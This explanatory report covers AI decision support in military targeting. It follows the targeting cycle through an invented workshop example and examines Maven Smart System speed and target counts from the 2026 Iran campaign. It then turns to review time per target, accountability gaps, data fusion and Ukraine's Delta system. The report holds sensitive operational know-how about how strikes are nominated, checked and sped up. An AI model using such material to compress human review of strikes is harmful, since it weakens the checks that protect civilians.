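# AI in military targeting: gains in speed, coordination, precision and records, and their cost to accountability

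## How a strike is decided and what it means to answer for it

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades. In the past ten years several have added artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and applies them to new data. It picks out vehicles in drone footage, merges reports from many sensors, proposes targets and suggests weapons. Most of this software advises the people who order strikes, and specialists call it an AI decision support system. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to US forces.

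Supporters credit AI targeting systems with speed, better coordination between units, greater precision and fuller records. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The same campaign included the strike on a school in the town of Minab. Critics argue that the more of the work software does, the harder it becomes to establish which person decided what. The question is whether a force can use AI to strike faster and more accurately and still say who decided, on what basis, and who answers for a mistake.

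### One building, from suspicion to strike

The targeting cycle runs from a commander's aim to the assessment of a strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, issued in November 2021, divides the cycle into six phases, which overlap and repeat in practice. An invented example, a building at the edge of a town, shows what people do in each phase. An old file lists the building as a tractor-repair shop, a bakery rents the eastern end, and a force at war suspects that the enemy assembles attack drones in the rest.

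In the first phase, the commander sets an objective, such as halting the enemy's drone attacks within two weeks. The building is considered as a target only once someone connects it to that objective, because under the doctrine nothing becomes an important target "merely because it exists".

The second phase, target development, requires most of the thinking. An intelligence analyst studies satellite images, intercepted calls and the old file. The Air Force distinguishes a target's physical features, which sensors can pick up, from its function, which people usually cannot observe directly and may have to reach by "speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning". Here, the analyst can see the loading bay and the lorries but has to infer that the site is a drone workshop, and the whole case for the strike depends on that inference.

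A target developer, whom the Air Force calls a "targeteer", takes that conclusion and asks whether losing the workshop would slow the attacks or the enemy would move to another shed within days. If the answer favours a strike, the developer writes a target nomination, a proposal that the force consider the building for attack. Experts from the national intelligence agencies then vet the nomination by testing whether the intelligence and analysis behind it are sound. In the next check, validation, staff ask whether the building still matters to the enemy's drone production and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. Validation continues until the force strikes the building or drops it as a target, so a nomination that passed vetting in March could fail validation in April because the enemy had moved out.

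The lawyer, a judge advocate in US forces, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders about when and how it may use violence. In this case the lawyer would want to know how many people work in the bakery, and at what hours. Staff then enter the building on one of three lists: targets open to attack, targets under restrictions, and places the force must not strike. They rank the approved candidates and send the ranked list to the joint force commander.

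Specialists also match weapons to the building, estimating how likely each is to do the damage the force wants. A small bomb on the western end might spare the bakery. The commander then approves the ranked list, "either entirely or in part", and the staff turn it into orders. The commander's signature may cover hundreds of places, so an investigator who proves that the commander approved the list still has to find out how much the commander knew about this building.

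In the fifth phase, the flying unit plans the mission and must itself confirm that the targeting information is valid. The Air Force tells units to check aim-point coordinates, fuse settings and likely harm to surroundings when they cannot receive the data electronically, so better electronic links make that particular check less frequent. In the last phase, assessment, staff determine whether the strike wrecked the workshop and whether the drone attacks slowed. They could do both well without finding out what happened to the bakers.

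Commanders are formally responsible for targeting, but people below them do most of the work. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of it. By the time a commander sees a building proposed as a target, other people have decided what it is, why it matters and which doubts are worth mentioning.

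All this takes time, which the staff have when the target is deliberate, meaning that the force chooses and prepares it in advance. A dynamic target turns up too late for the plan but still meets the commander's criteria. The Air Force warns against confusing dynamic targets with moving ones. The workshop would be a dynamic target, even after thirty years on the same spot, if the analyst first noticed it on the fourth night of the campaign, with drones coming out of its doors. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint doctrine, divides dynamic targeting into the steps find, fix, track, target and engage. The staff detect something, pin down its location, keep it in view, choose and clear a response, and strike. They face the same questions about function, civilians and law, but have minutes to settle them where the deliberate process might allow weeks.

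In US doctrine, a "target" is anything a force is considering for attack or some other action, so a count of targets may be a count of proposals, approvals or strikes. The United States entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, because NATO defines a target more broadly than US forces do.

### Where AI enters

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating military AI as one thing, because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. The objection applies here because several quite different programs might be involved in the decision about the invented building, and each can go wrong in its own way.

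Object recognition is the oldest use of AI in Maven. A model trained on labelled pictures marks vehicles, aircraft or weapons in new images. In an image of the workshop, it might draw boxes around four lorries and a stack of long crates. Even if it identifies them all correctly, the analyst still has to infer what happens inside the building.

Other software combines data feeds. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which brings together satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. According to the company, it alerts users when conditions they have set are met. An analyst might ask for an alert whenever a lorry from a known launch site stops at an unlisted address. The workshop then comes under suspicion because the software has linked two records, neither of which looks alarming alone. An error in either record would make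 the link unreliable.

Software can then rank the nominations by their apparent value or urgency. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that such a system influences which potential targets its users see and concentrate on. An analyst with an hour to spare will study the building ranked ninth and may never open the file on the one ranked three hundredth. The ranking therefore shapes the user's choice, even though the user keeps full formal power to make it.

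Other programs match weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of Maven that Stanley gave in March 2026. A few mouse clicks turned a mark on a map into a "detection", which then entered a workflow. The software proposed courses of action and helped users choose the best aircraft or weapon. The user could then act against the target, "all from one system", Stanley said. The work had previously required eight or nine systems.

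Suppliers advertise large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for drafting reports, briefings and explanations. The danger here is harder to notice. If an analyst writes that the building is "possibly" a drone workshop and a model's summary omits "possibly", the commander will read as certain something that no person said was certain.

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort decision support by whether it describes what the data contain, predicts what may happen, or prescribes what to do. A system describes when it draws boxes around lorries, predicts when it forecasts that the workshop will ship drones tonight, and prescribes when it recommends a bomb. Many systems do more than one of these. An officer can check a description against the image, but a prescription is harder to check because it combines facts, forecasts and a view of what matters in one line on a screen.

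Militaries had computer decision support in the 1970s, but those programs followed rules that people had written. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer each time, and an investigator can redo the calculation. When a model has learned from millions of examples, even its developers may struggle to trace why it marked one building and not the one next to it.

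### Advice and autonomy

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. Blanchard and Bruun place it in the execution phase of the cycle, whereas decision support can appear in every phase. They add that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. With decision support, protection therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the system's output.

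A change of setting can move a system across the line between the two. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. An investigator has to find out which mode was in use that day, because the product's name does not show it. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official drew a related line for Maven, arguing that a platform that military forces use to command and control the attack itself is "fundamentally different" from one that proposes targets for people to review. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders.)

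Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude from research on autonomy in weapons that a human "in the loop" guarantees no particular quality of judgement, and this applies even when the software only advises. They are also wary of the word "support", because it assumes that the software helps. Developers make some of the relevant judgements long before any strike, when they decide what a typical target looks like, and the officer who approves the attack on the workshop may never have met them.

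### Maven from pilot project to permanent programme

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, under Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, to relieve analysts who were searching drone video by eye. Military intelligence units were using it against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria by the end of that year. Google contributed computer-vision expertise until 2018, when its employees protested and the company declined to renew the contract. Palantir was among the firms that later built the platform. Around 2022 the Pentagon began dividing the work between its Chief Digital and AI Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. According to Palantir, the agency's part, known simply as Maven, became a programme of record in 2023, meaning a lasting programme with its own line in the defence budget. For the Maven Smart System, which followed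 a separate path, the Defense Department signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth $480 million in May 2024, and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make this platform a programme of record too, by the end of September.

By then every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, was using the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official whom Harper quoted. Harper wrote that the move to a permanent programme was still to come, at the end of the month. Other countries are also buying the platform. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making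 with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported a Polish contract in November.

### Three duties that software does not change

The law of war binds the people who plan an attack and decide on it, whether a person or a machine proposed the target. Three duties matter most, and the treaty that sets them out most fully is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core of all three duties as binding.

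Distinction means that a force may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A workshop that assembles drones would meet that standard, but one that repairs tractors for local farmers would not. A force that is wrong about how a building is used can therefore be wrong about whether it may attack at all.

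Under the rule of proportionality, a force must not attack a genuine military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates. The expected harm includes harm to the bakers, so the hour of the strike matters if the bakery is empty by evening. Because the test depends on what the decision-makers could reasonably expect beforehand, the number of civilians killed does not settle whether a strike was lawful, even if nobody died. An investigator also needs to know what information the commander had at the time.

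The duty to take precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the means available, so a force whose software can retrieve last week's image of the workshop in seconds will find it hard to argue that it had no time to check the image.

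According to Blanchard and Bruun, the legal worry about decision support is that people will rely on it too much. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can leave the person who should be making these assessments passively approving what the machine produces.

### Three tests of accountability

Suppose the force strikes the workshop, kills two bakers, and then learns that the workshop had been repairing tractors. Accountability means that identifiable people or organizations must explain the decision to strike, can be judged for it, and must answer for its consequences. A force may meet one of these three requirements but not the others.

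A sufficient explanation of the decision would name the person who reclassified the building and identify the images and calls that person relied on. It would also include what the software contributed, what doubts anyone raised, and what the commander had seen before approving the list. "The system flagged it" explains very little, as does a signature on a list of three hundred targets.

Judging someone for a strike requires a standard, a body with the power to apply it, and a decision-maker who had a real chance to decide otherwise. The standard may be the three legal duties or the force's own procedures, and the body may be a command inquiry, a court or a legislature. Criminal guilt is only one possible finding, since an officer can be careless without committing a crime. Judgment is difficult when the analyst trusted the model, the developer trusted the analyst, the lawyer trusted the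 file and the commander trusted all of them, each on reasonable grounds. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when serious harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible.

One test of accountability is whether repair and reform follow a mistaken strike. Repair means acknowledging the deaths and compensating the families. Reform means correcting the entry for the building and finding out why it was wrong. This test matters more when software is involved, because a model that misclassified one repair shop may have misclassified others for the same reason, and some of them may still be on the target list. With software, one correction can also reach every user.

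A government can compensate a family without explaining the strike, discipline an officer without correcting the faulty data, or keep a perfect log that no outside body may read. Feinberg promised that permanent status for Maven would create "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management", but this concerned who tests, pays for and fixes the software. That could help with reform, but it does not identify who must answer for what happened to the bakers.

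How fully a strike is explained also depends on who asks. DefenseScoop asked all eleven combatant commands about the transition, and the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. The office in charge of the platform has since become the Super Intelligence Office, and *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that experts were urging it to publish the kind of information its predecessor used to supply. A secret inquiry may fully explain a strike to the chain of command but give no explanation to the legislators who fund the system or the families of the people it helped to kill.

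## How much time AI saves, and how much is left for checking

A commander can answer for a strike on the workshop only if somebody had time to check whether the building was a workshop. Officials often give figures for how much faster AI makes their work, but these figures measure different things. To test such a claim, a legislator or investigator needs to know which step of the targeting cycle became faster, what it was compared with, and how the force used the time it saved.

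How a force uses the time AI saves matters most for accountability, though people tend to overlook it. The force can use a saved hour to strike more targets, do the same work with fewer people, strike sooner, or check more carefully, but it can use each hour for only one of these.

### Which step became faster

Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran Operation Epic Fury. On 11 March 2026, the twelfth day of the campaign, he said in a video that AI tools could turn "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he did not identify the systems. He also did not say which processes he meant or how long they had taken before. He was probably describing searches, because he had just been talking about sifting large amounts of data and he insisted that people would always make the final decision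 on what to shoot.

If so, the statement is easy to believe but implies little about the time from first suspicion to strike. Suppose staff used to spend six hours searching old images and intercepts for the workshop and another six on vetting, legal review and the choice of weapon. Software that cuts the search to ten seconds would roughly halve the total. To get the whole decision down to seconds, staff would also have to cut the six hours in which people look for mistakes.

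A Navy claim is easier to test because it includes a specific task and two times. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, an AI program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. An auditor could ask planners to do the task both ways and compare the plans. The times alone do not show whether the faster plan was as good, or how the planners used the time saved.

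The Army divides targeting into decide, detect, deliver and assess. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, matches AI methods to each step: forecasting the enemy's moves, recognising targets, pairing them with weapons and estimating damage. He expects AI to save a lot of time in the detect step, where it would help staff work out a target's function, which is central to the case against the workshop. Crifasi also reports that researchers treat time as the "most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting. Time is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether staff correctly judged if the building assembles drones or repairs tractors.

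### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco (2024) made the best-known comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System. She wrote that the corps, using roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

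Probasco's evidence came from a visit to one exercise in June 2023 and from interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, whom she did not quote by name. The exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, which had no civilian buildings beside them. She was studying how the Army got the software built, not testing it, so she did not define "performance" or measure how often either cell correctly identified what it was looking at. The figure of 20 also covers only the cell and leaves out the people at the 21 or more companies that worked on the software.

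General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became. This let the developers change direction without having to meet a fixed list of technical milestones. It also means the most quoted result measures what the project's leaders had asked the developers to improve.

The comparison has since lost some of its context. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, wrote in the summary of a 2026 report that a 20-person team had accomplished what "had required a team of 2,000", and did not mention that the 20 were on an exercise. Even taken at face value, the comparison is about labour, and suggests that the corps could do a job with a hundredth of the staff. In that case the saving went into a smaller headquarters, with fewer people who might have noticed something wrong.

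Probasco also reported that the Army leaders next wanted to make a thousand "high-quality decisions" in an hour. If a cell of 20 made them all, it would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each. The decisions were to include "choosing and dismissing targets", so the leaders did not mean a thousand strikes. A staff could reach the same total by dismissing 900 targets or by approving 900, with very different results.

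### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

GZERO Media (2026), summarising Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 history of Project Maven, reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the fivefold figure to an anonymous National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official whom Manson quotes. The official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. If the tenfold increase brought the rate to 1,000, the system started at about 100 targets a day. Neither source explains how these rates were measured.

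"Processing" 5,000 targets a day could mean that software marked objects in images, that staff completed target nominations, or that a commander approved them. Manson places much of the gain in the "find and fix" steps, before anyone authorises a strike. In an interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said that the language models were speeding up the procedures that allow a quick decision, not finding the targets themselves. The safest reading is that the system can handle 5,000 candidate targets a day. The figure doesn't measure how many of them people can check.

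Known use has been far lower. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, gives figures for the XVIII Airborne Corps's use of Maven in Ukraine after the Russian invasion of 2022. On some days the corps passed the Ukrainians 70 potential targets, and on its busiest day 267. It called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. They were closer to nominations than to strikes, because the Ukrainians decided what to attack.

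### What the Epic Fury totals count

On 2 March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first figure for Iran. He put the opening attack at "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours", according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, a transcript from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. Caine counted Israel's strikes separately. In his video of 11 March, Cooper raised the US total to more than 5,500.

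CENTCOM also reported running totals of targets struck: about 6,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), more than 11,000 by 28 March in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and more than 13,000 by 6 April in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The daily averages below are based on the differences between these totals, and are rough because the totals are round numbers.

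| Days of the campaign | Targets struck by the end of the period | Average per day in the period | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | Department of War |
| 2–13 | about 6,000 | 420 | CENTCOM |
| 14–29 | more than 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| 30–38 | more than 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

The first day was exceptional, perhaps because the attack followed what Caine described in his briefing as months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against this set of targets. A long list prepared in advance, with enough aircraft and missiles waiting, would raise the number of targets whatever software the staff used. The Maven Smart System therefore may not explain all of the first day's thousand targets, which CSIS presents as ten times what was possible before the system. Over the 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day, or 7 per cent of the capacity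 that Manson reported. Something other than target processing must have held the rate down, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or places worth hitting.

Officials have also mixed their units. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House announced on 8 April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, including more than 2,000 for command and control and 1,450 belonging to Iran's industrial base. Five weeks later, in *Statement for the Record*, Cooper (2026) told the Senate of more than 13,500 "strikes", including more than 2,000 on command and control and more than 1,450 on weapons factories. Bombing one factory twice counts as one target but two strikes, so either US forces hit the average factory only once or someone used the two words interchangeably. The flight figures also conflict. CENTCOM reported more than 11,000 combat flights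 in the first 29 days, while Cooper reported just over 10,200 sorties for all 38, so either they counted different things or one of them was wrong.

Others introduce more errors when they repeat the totals. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, put the count at 13,000 after one month, when CENTCOM's figure was 11,000. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, gave a figure of 13,500 strikes and linked to a Reuters story of 20 March, but the total did not get that high until more than two weeks after that story.

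These totals also do not cover the whole war. The Pentagon says Epic Fury ended on 5 May (LaPorta, *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*). By 23 July, US forces had bombed Iran for 13 nights in a row (Singh, 2026, *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*). In November, US officials told NBC News that the Pentagon had not disclosed most of its strikes from the previous two months (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran*).

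The official totals also leave out how many nominations staff reviewed and how many they rejected, so outsiders can tell how fast the force struck but not how carefully it checked its targets.

### Minutes per target

A simple calculation gives a sense of what volume does to review:

person-minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ targets

If 20 people each review targets for 12 hours a day, they have 14,400 minutes between them. That is enough for one person to spend 14.4 minutes on each target at 1,000 targets a day, or 2.9 minutes at 5,000. Spending half an hour on each target would take about 42 reviewers at 1,000 a day and 208 at 5,000. The figure of 20 is hypothetical. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets for Epic Fury, and the real number may have been many times higher.

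The formula overstates the time available to review each target. It leaves out the time reviewers spend eating, attending briefings and waiting for files to load. If an analyst and a lawyer must both examine each target, each has 7.2 minutes instead of 14.4. Rejected nominations also take time, so the formula should divide by the number of nominations reviewed. A staff that rejects half of all nominations must review 2,000 to approve 1,000 targets, which again halves the time for each.

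The formula is too harsh in another respect, because it treats every target as if the review began that morning. People may have studied a headquarters on Caine's list for years before the first day, in which case they only need to confirm that nothing has changed. The average of 14.4 minutes also hides how a sensible staff would divide its time. It might spend one minute on a missile battery in open desert and three hours on a building in a town.

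An investigator can replace the assumptions with facts by asking for the duty roster, the number of nominations per shift, and the times when reviewers opened and closed each file. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing intelligence is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure in minutes.

### Whether speed buys deliberation

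Supporters of these systems reply that speed gives people more time to think. Their best evidence is an estimate from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven. In an interview that CSIS quotes, he recalled that before such tools people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and "like 3 percent" analysing it.

If Cukor's estimate is roughly right, 14.4 minutes per target, with all the material already on the screen, equals the time his analysts spent thinking in eight hours of work. A short review today therefore need not be less thorough than a longer one was before. This argument weakens as the number of targets grows, because 2.9 minutes per target equals the thinking time in only about an hour and a half of the old work.

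The people who set the workload decide whether the time saved is spent on more thought. Once software retrieves the information, the analyst can spend all ten hours on the workshop, or 18 minutes on each of 33 buildings. A commander who measures output will see the second as a great success, although no building gets more thought than before.

CSIS concludes that the Maven Smart System can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", partly because the interface lets people validate the labels that AI puts on images. But a tired reviewer with hundreds of labels left may not check them, even though the interface allows it. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, argues that people have less room to deliberate when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them. She wants commanders and operators to have the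 training, time, authority and institutional backing to evaluate what the software produces. Hudson similarly argues that automation bias is hard to resist when a reviewer has only seconds and cannot see the underlying data.

An auditor could use records to test whether the time AI saves goes into checking. The auditor would take comparable targets from before and after the software arrived and compare how long staff spent on verification, how many independent sources they consulted, and how recent the newest image was. If staff use the saved time for checking, these measures should improve, or at least hold steady while the number of targets rises. The share of nominations that reviewers reject could also help, but a falling share may mean either that reviewers have stopped checking or that the nominations have improved. To tell which, the auditor would have to give a sample of approved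 targets to analysts who hadn't seen them before and allow them plenty of time.

Nobody has published such a comparison, and the public evidence mostly suggests that the time saved goes to uses other than checking. The XVIII Airborne Corps figure is for a smaller staff, and Manson's is for more targets. Cooper spoke of deciding "faster than the enemy can react", which would use the time saved to act faster. Manson also told GZERO Media of an Army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. One targeter's experience cannot represent a whole force, but it is a report of how someone used the time, which the general assurances do not provide.

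Software could also make checking faster. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI tools lack features for preventing such harm because militaries seldom request them. A tool that can search 179 data feeds for drone parts could presumably also search them for signs that a bakery has opened at the same address. Lewis considers it even more important to check the results after a strike, because a force that doesn't cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

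### What speed is worth against a launcher and a factory

The military case for speed is strongest when the target will soon be gone. Suppose a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel, fires and is back under cover within 20 minutes. A force that needs 40 minutes from detection to impact will miss it, but one that needs 15 may destroy the launcher before it fires again. Speed can also protect civilians, because a shorter gap between the last check of the target and the strike leaves less time for a bus to pull up alongside. Manson told Bateman that in Ukraine the gap between the Americans finding something and the Ukrainians acting on it was sometimes only seconds.

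Speed also helps keep an enemy from recovering. According to Klare, US officials value Maven for selecting and reselecting targets quickly, so that Iran has no time to rebuild what it has lost. Caine said on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent since the start of the campaign and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. The officials wanted this kind of result, but nobody has shown how much of it came from faster software and how much from the amount of bombing.

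The gain is less clear over a longer period. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Cooper had told Washington the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping.

How much speed mattered in Epic Fury depends on how many targets could move, and the Pentagon has not published a breakdown. Manson expected that many were moving or had not been listed beforehand. Cooper told the Senate about roughly 800 strikes on drone-launching units and drone storage, some of which must have been urgent. But he also listed the 1,450 strikes on weapons factories, and Caine said planners had prepared hundreds of targets in advance.

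A factory that has stood in the same place for 20 years will be there tomorrow, so a force gains little by identifying it in seconds. Speed matters more when an enemy commander is visiting for an hour, or when the force wants to hit hundreds of sites at once, before the enemy can empty them. A surprise attack of that kind needs fast coordination on the day, but staff can do most of the verification in the preceding weeks. They still need to check the sites again shortly before launch, because the file on a site known for years may be out of date. Reporters have attributed the strike on the school at Minab, on the first day of the campaign, to outdated intelligence.

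A reviewer who takes another ten minutes to check a mobile launcher may lose the target, but for most fixed sites the same delay only pushes the strike back in the day's schedule. If a staff approved a strike on a long-known building after three minutes, it probably hurried because of the number of targets it had to get through, and an investigator should find out who set that number.

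## How AI joins up data and units, and who owns the result

Armed forces use AI to gather the images, intercepts and old files that reviewers need to check a building in a few minutes, and to pass approved targets to units that can reach them. They describe the gain as better coordination. But joining up data also spreads mistakes further and makes it harder to say whose mistakes they were.

### From separate feeds to a single order

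In 2024 CENTCOM's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources, according to Manson, and industry sources have told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Data that can matter to a strike include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many of the systems that supply these data were built with their own formats, and before Maven an analyst might have had to compare printouts from terminals in different places.

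Specialists call combining such sources data fusion. It begins by expressing every item's place and time in the same terms. Otherwise, one lorry could appear at two points 40 metres apart and look like two. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield system, holds terrain photographs that share one coordinate system and scale, and the military added more than 1,700 of them in July 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *See more, plan more precisely*.

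The software then matches items that seem to concern the same thing. Suppose a drone films a lorry outside the suspected drone workshop at 14:05, and at 14:40 someone nearby makes a suspicious phone call. A rule that somebody has set determines whether the screen shows these as connected. A rule that links items within 500 metres and one hour of each other covers 25 times the area and 12 times the period of one that allows 100 metres and five minutes. If traffic is evenly spread, the looser rule will produce about 300 times as many matches by chance, but the stricter one will miss real connections when a clock or a position is slightly off. An analyst who sees a line joining the two records may not know which rule was used.

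The matched items go onto a shared map, where users can turn a marked item into a task and compare the suggested aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Finally, once a person approves, Maven can send the target data and the fire order directly to the system that controls the Army's artillery, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026). In trials, a soldier approved and forwarded the information from a phone or tablet (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). Nobody has to retype coordinates, which saves time and removes a common source of error.

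### Ammunition and air sorties

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco asked whether such software could do for other military work what Maven had done for the XVIII Airborne Corps. They studied ammunition resupply for Army artillery and the 72-hour cycle in which US forces plan air sorties. They broke each process into its official steps, using military manuals, interviews and, for the air cycle, a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers. For each step they judged what software could take over, often by comparing it with how FedEx, UPS and Amazon schedule deliveries. They did not build or time anything, and the tools they propose do not yet exist, so the savings they report are estimates.

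Guns that receive targets faster through Maven run out of shells sooner. Planners have to forecast demand, collect stock reports, order ammunition and find a safe route for the lorries. They do much of this by voice, email and chat, and the stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already holds the planned targets. If it also held data on stocks and transport, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review. The paper predicts that a delivery plan would take minutes instead of many hours of staff work, but does not estimate how many people this would free.

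Air planning is harder, because every strike aircraft needs a weapon, a crew, a radio frequency and often a tanker and an escort. The study gives these times for the steps that AI might shorten:

| Step in the 72-hour cycle | Time now | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Develop targets and rank them | 24 hours | faster, no figure |
| Allocate and schedule aircraft | 12 to 18 hours | a few hours, including review |
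| Write and send the orders | 6 hours | the time needed to review and approve |

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that AI could speed up steps that add up to 60 of the 72 hours. Some of those steps overlap, so together they span 48 hours, from 60 hours before the flying day to 12 hours before it. They give figures for two steps, where AI would save between 14 and 20 hours if "a few hours" means three and reviewing the orders takes one, but they do not give a new total. They also doubt that software could reliably choose the weapon for each target and plan the attack, which they leave to experienced people.

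A shorter cycle would matter most when priorities change. Staff lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day, because one late addition can disrupt the plans for tankers, escorts and crews across the whole schedule. According to an eyewitness, General Tommy Franks grew repeatedly frustrated during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he had to wait three or four days to hit targets his staff had already prepared.

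Better coordination could also protect civilians. Planners have recently kept the target list in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different commands. If one headquarters learns that the workshop repairs tractors and moves it to the no-strike list on Tuesday, a planner elsewhere may still be using Monday's copy. A single current list would prevent that mistake. Unconnected databases also feature in accounts of the Minab school strike.

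The study found that the main obstacle is access to data, since companies already run the kind of software needed. In one of its examples, a target requires four missiles of a particular type. A squadron has two pilots and two aircraft that can each carry two of the missiles, but only the squadron knows whether the pilots are qualified to fire them. For 20 years the Pentagon has been telling its units to share data, most recently in a January 2026 memorandum. They now share intelligence and unit locations much better, but have made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, lorries and crew qualifications.

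Data owners are reluctant to share their data because other people might misread it, find errors in it or fail to understand its limits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these concerns reasonable, yet they want the Pentagon to "demolish" the barriers to sharing and have the owners help decide how the software uses their data. In a push for speed, the Pentagon is likely to give the owners' role less weight than it deserves. For example, the clerk who keeps the file on a building may know that nobody has checked the entry since 2011, but users of the shared map will see only the label unless that information is attached to the entry.

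### Delta in Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta system began as a digital map and grew into a set of programs that most of the country's military uses in wartime, from front-line soldiers to top commanders, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Companies such as Palantir also supply Ukraine with tools for combining data, but the government wanted direct control of the system that connects its forces. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered the use of Delta at all levels as "the unified source for data exchange" (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*).

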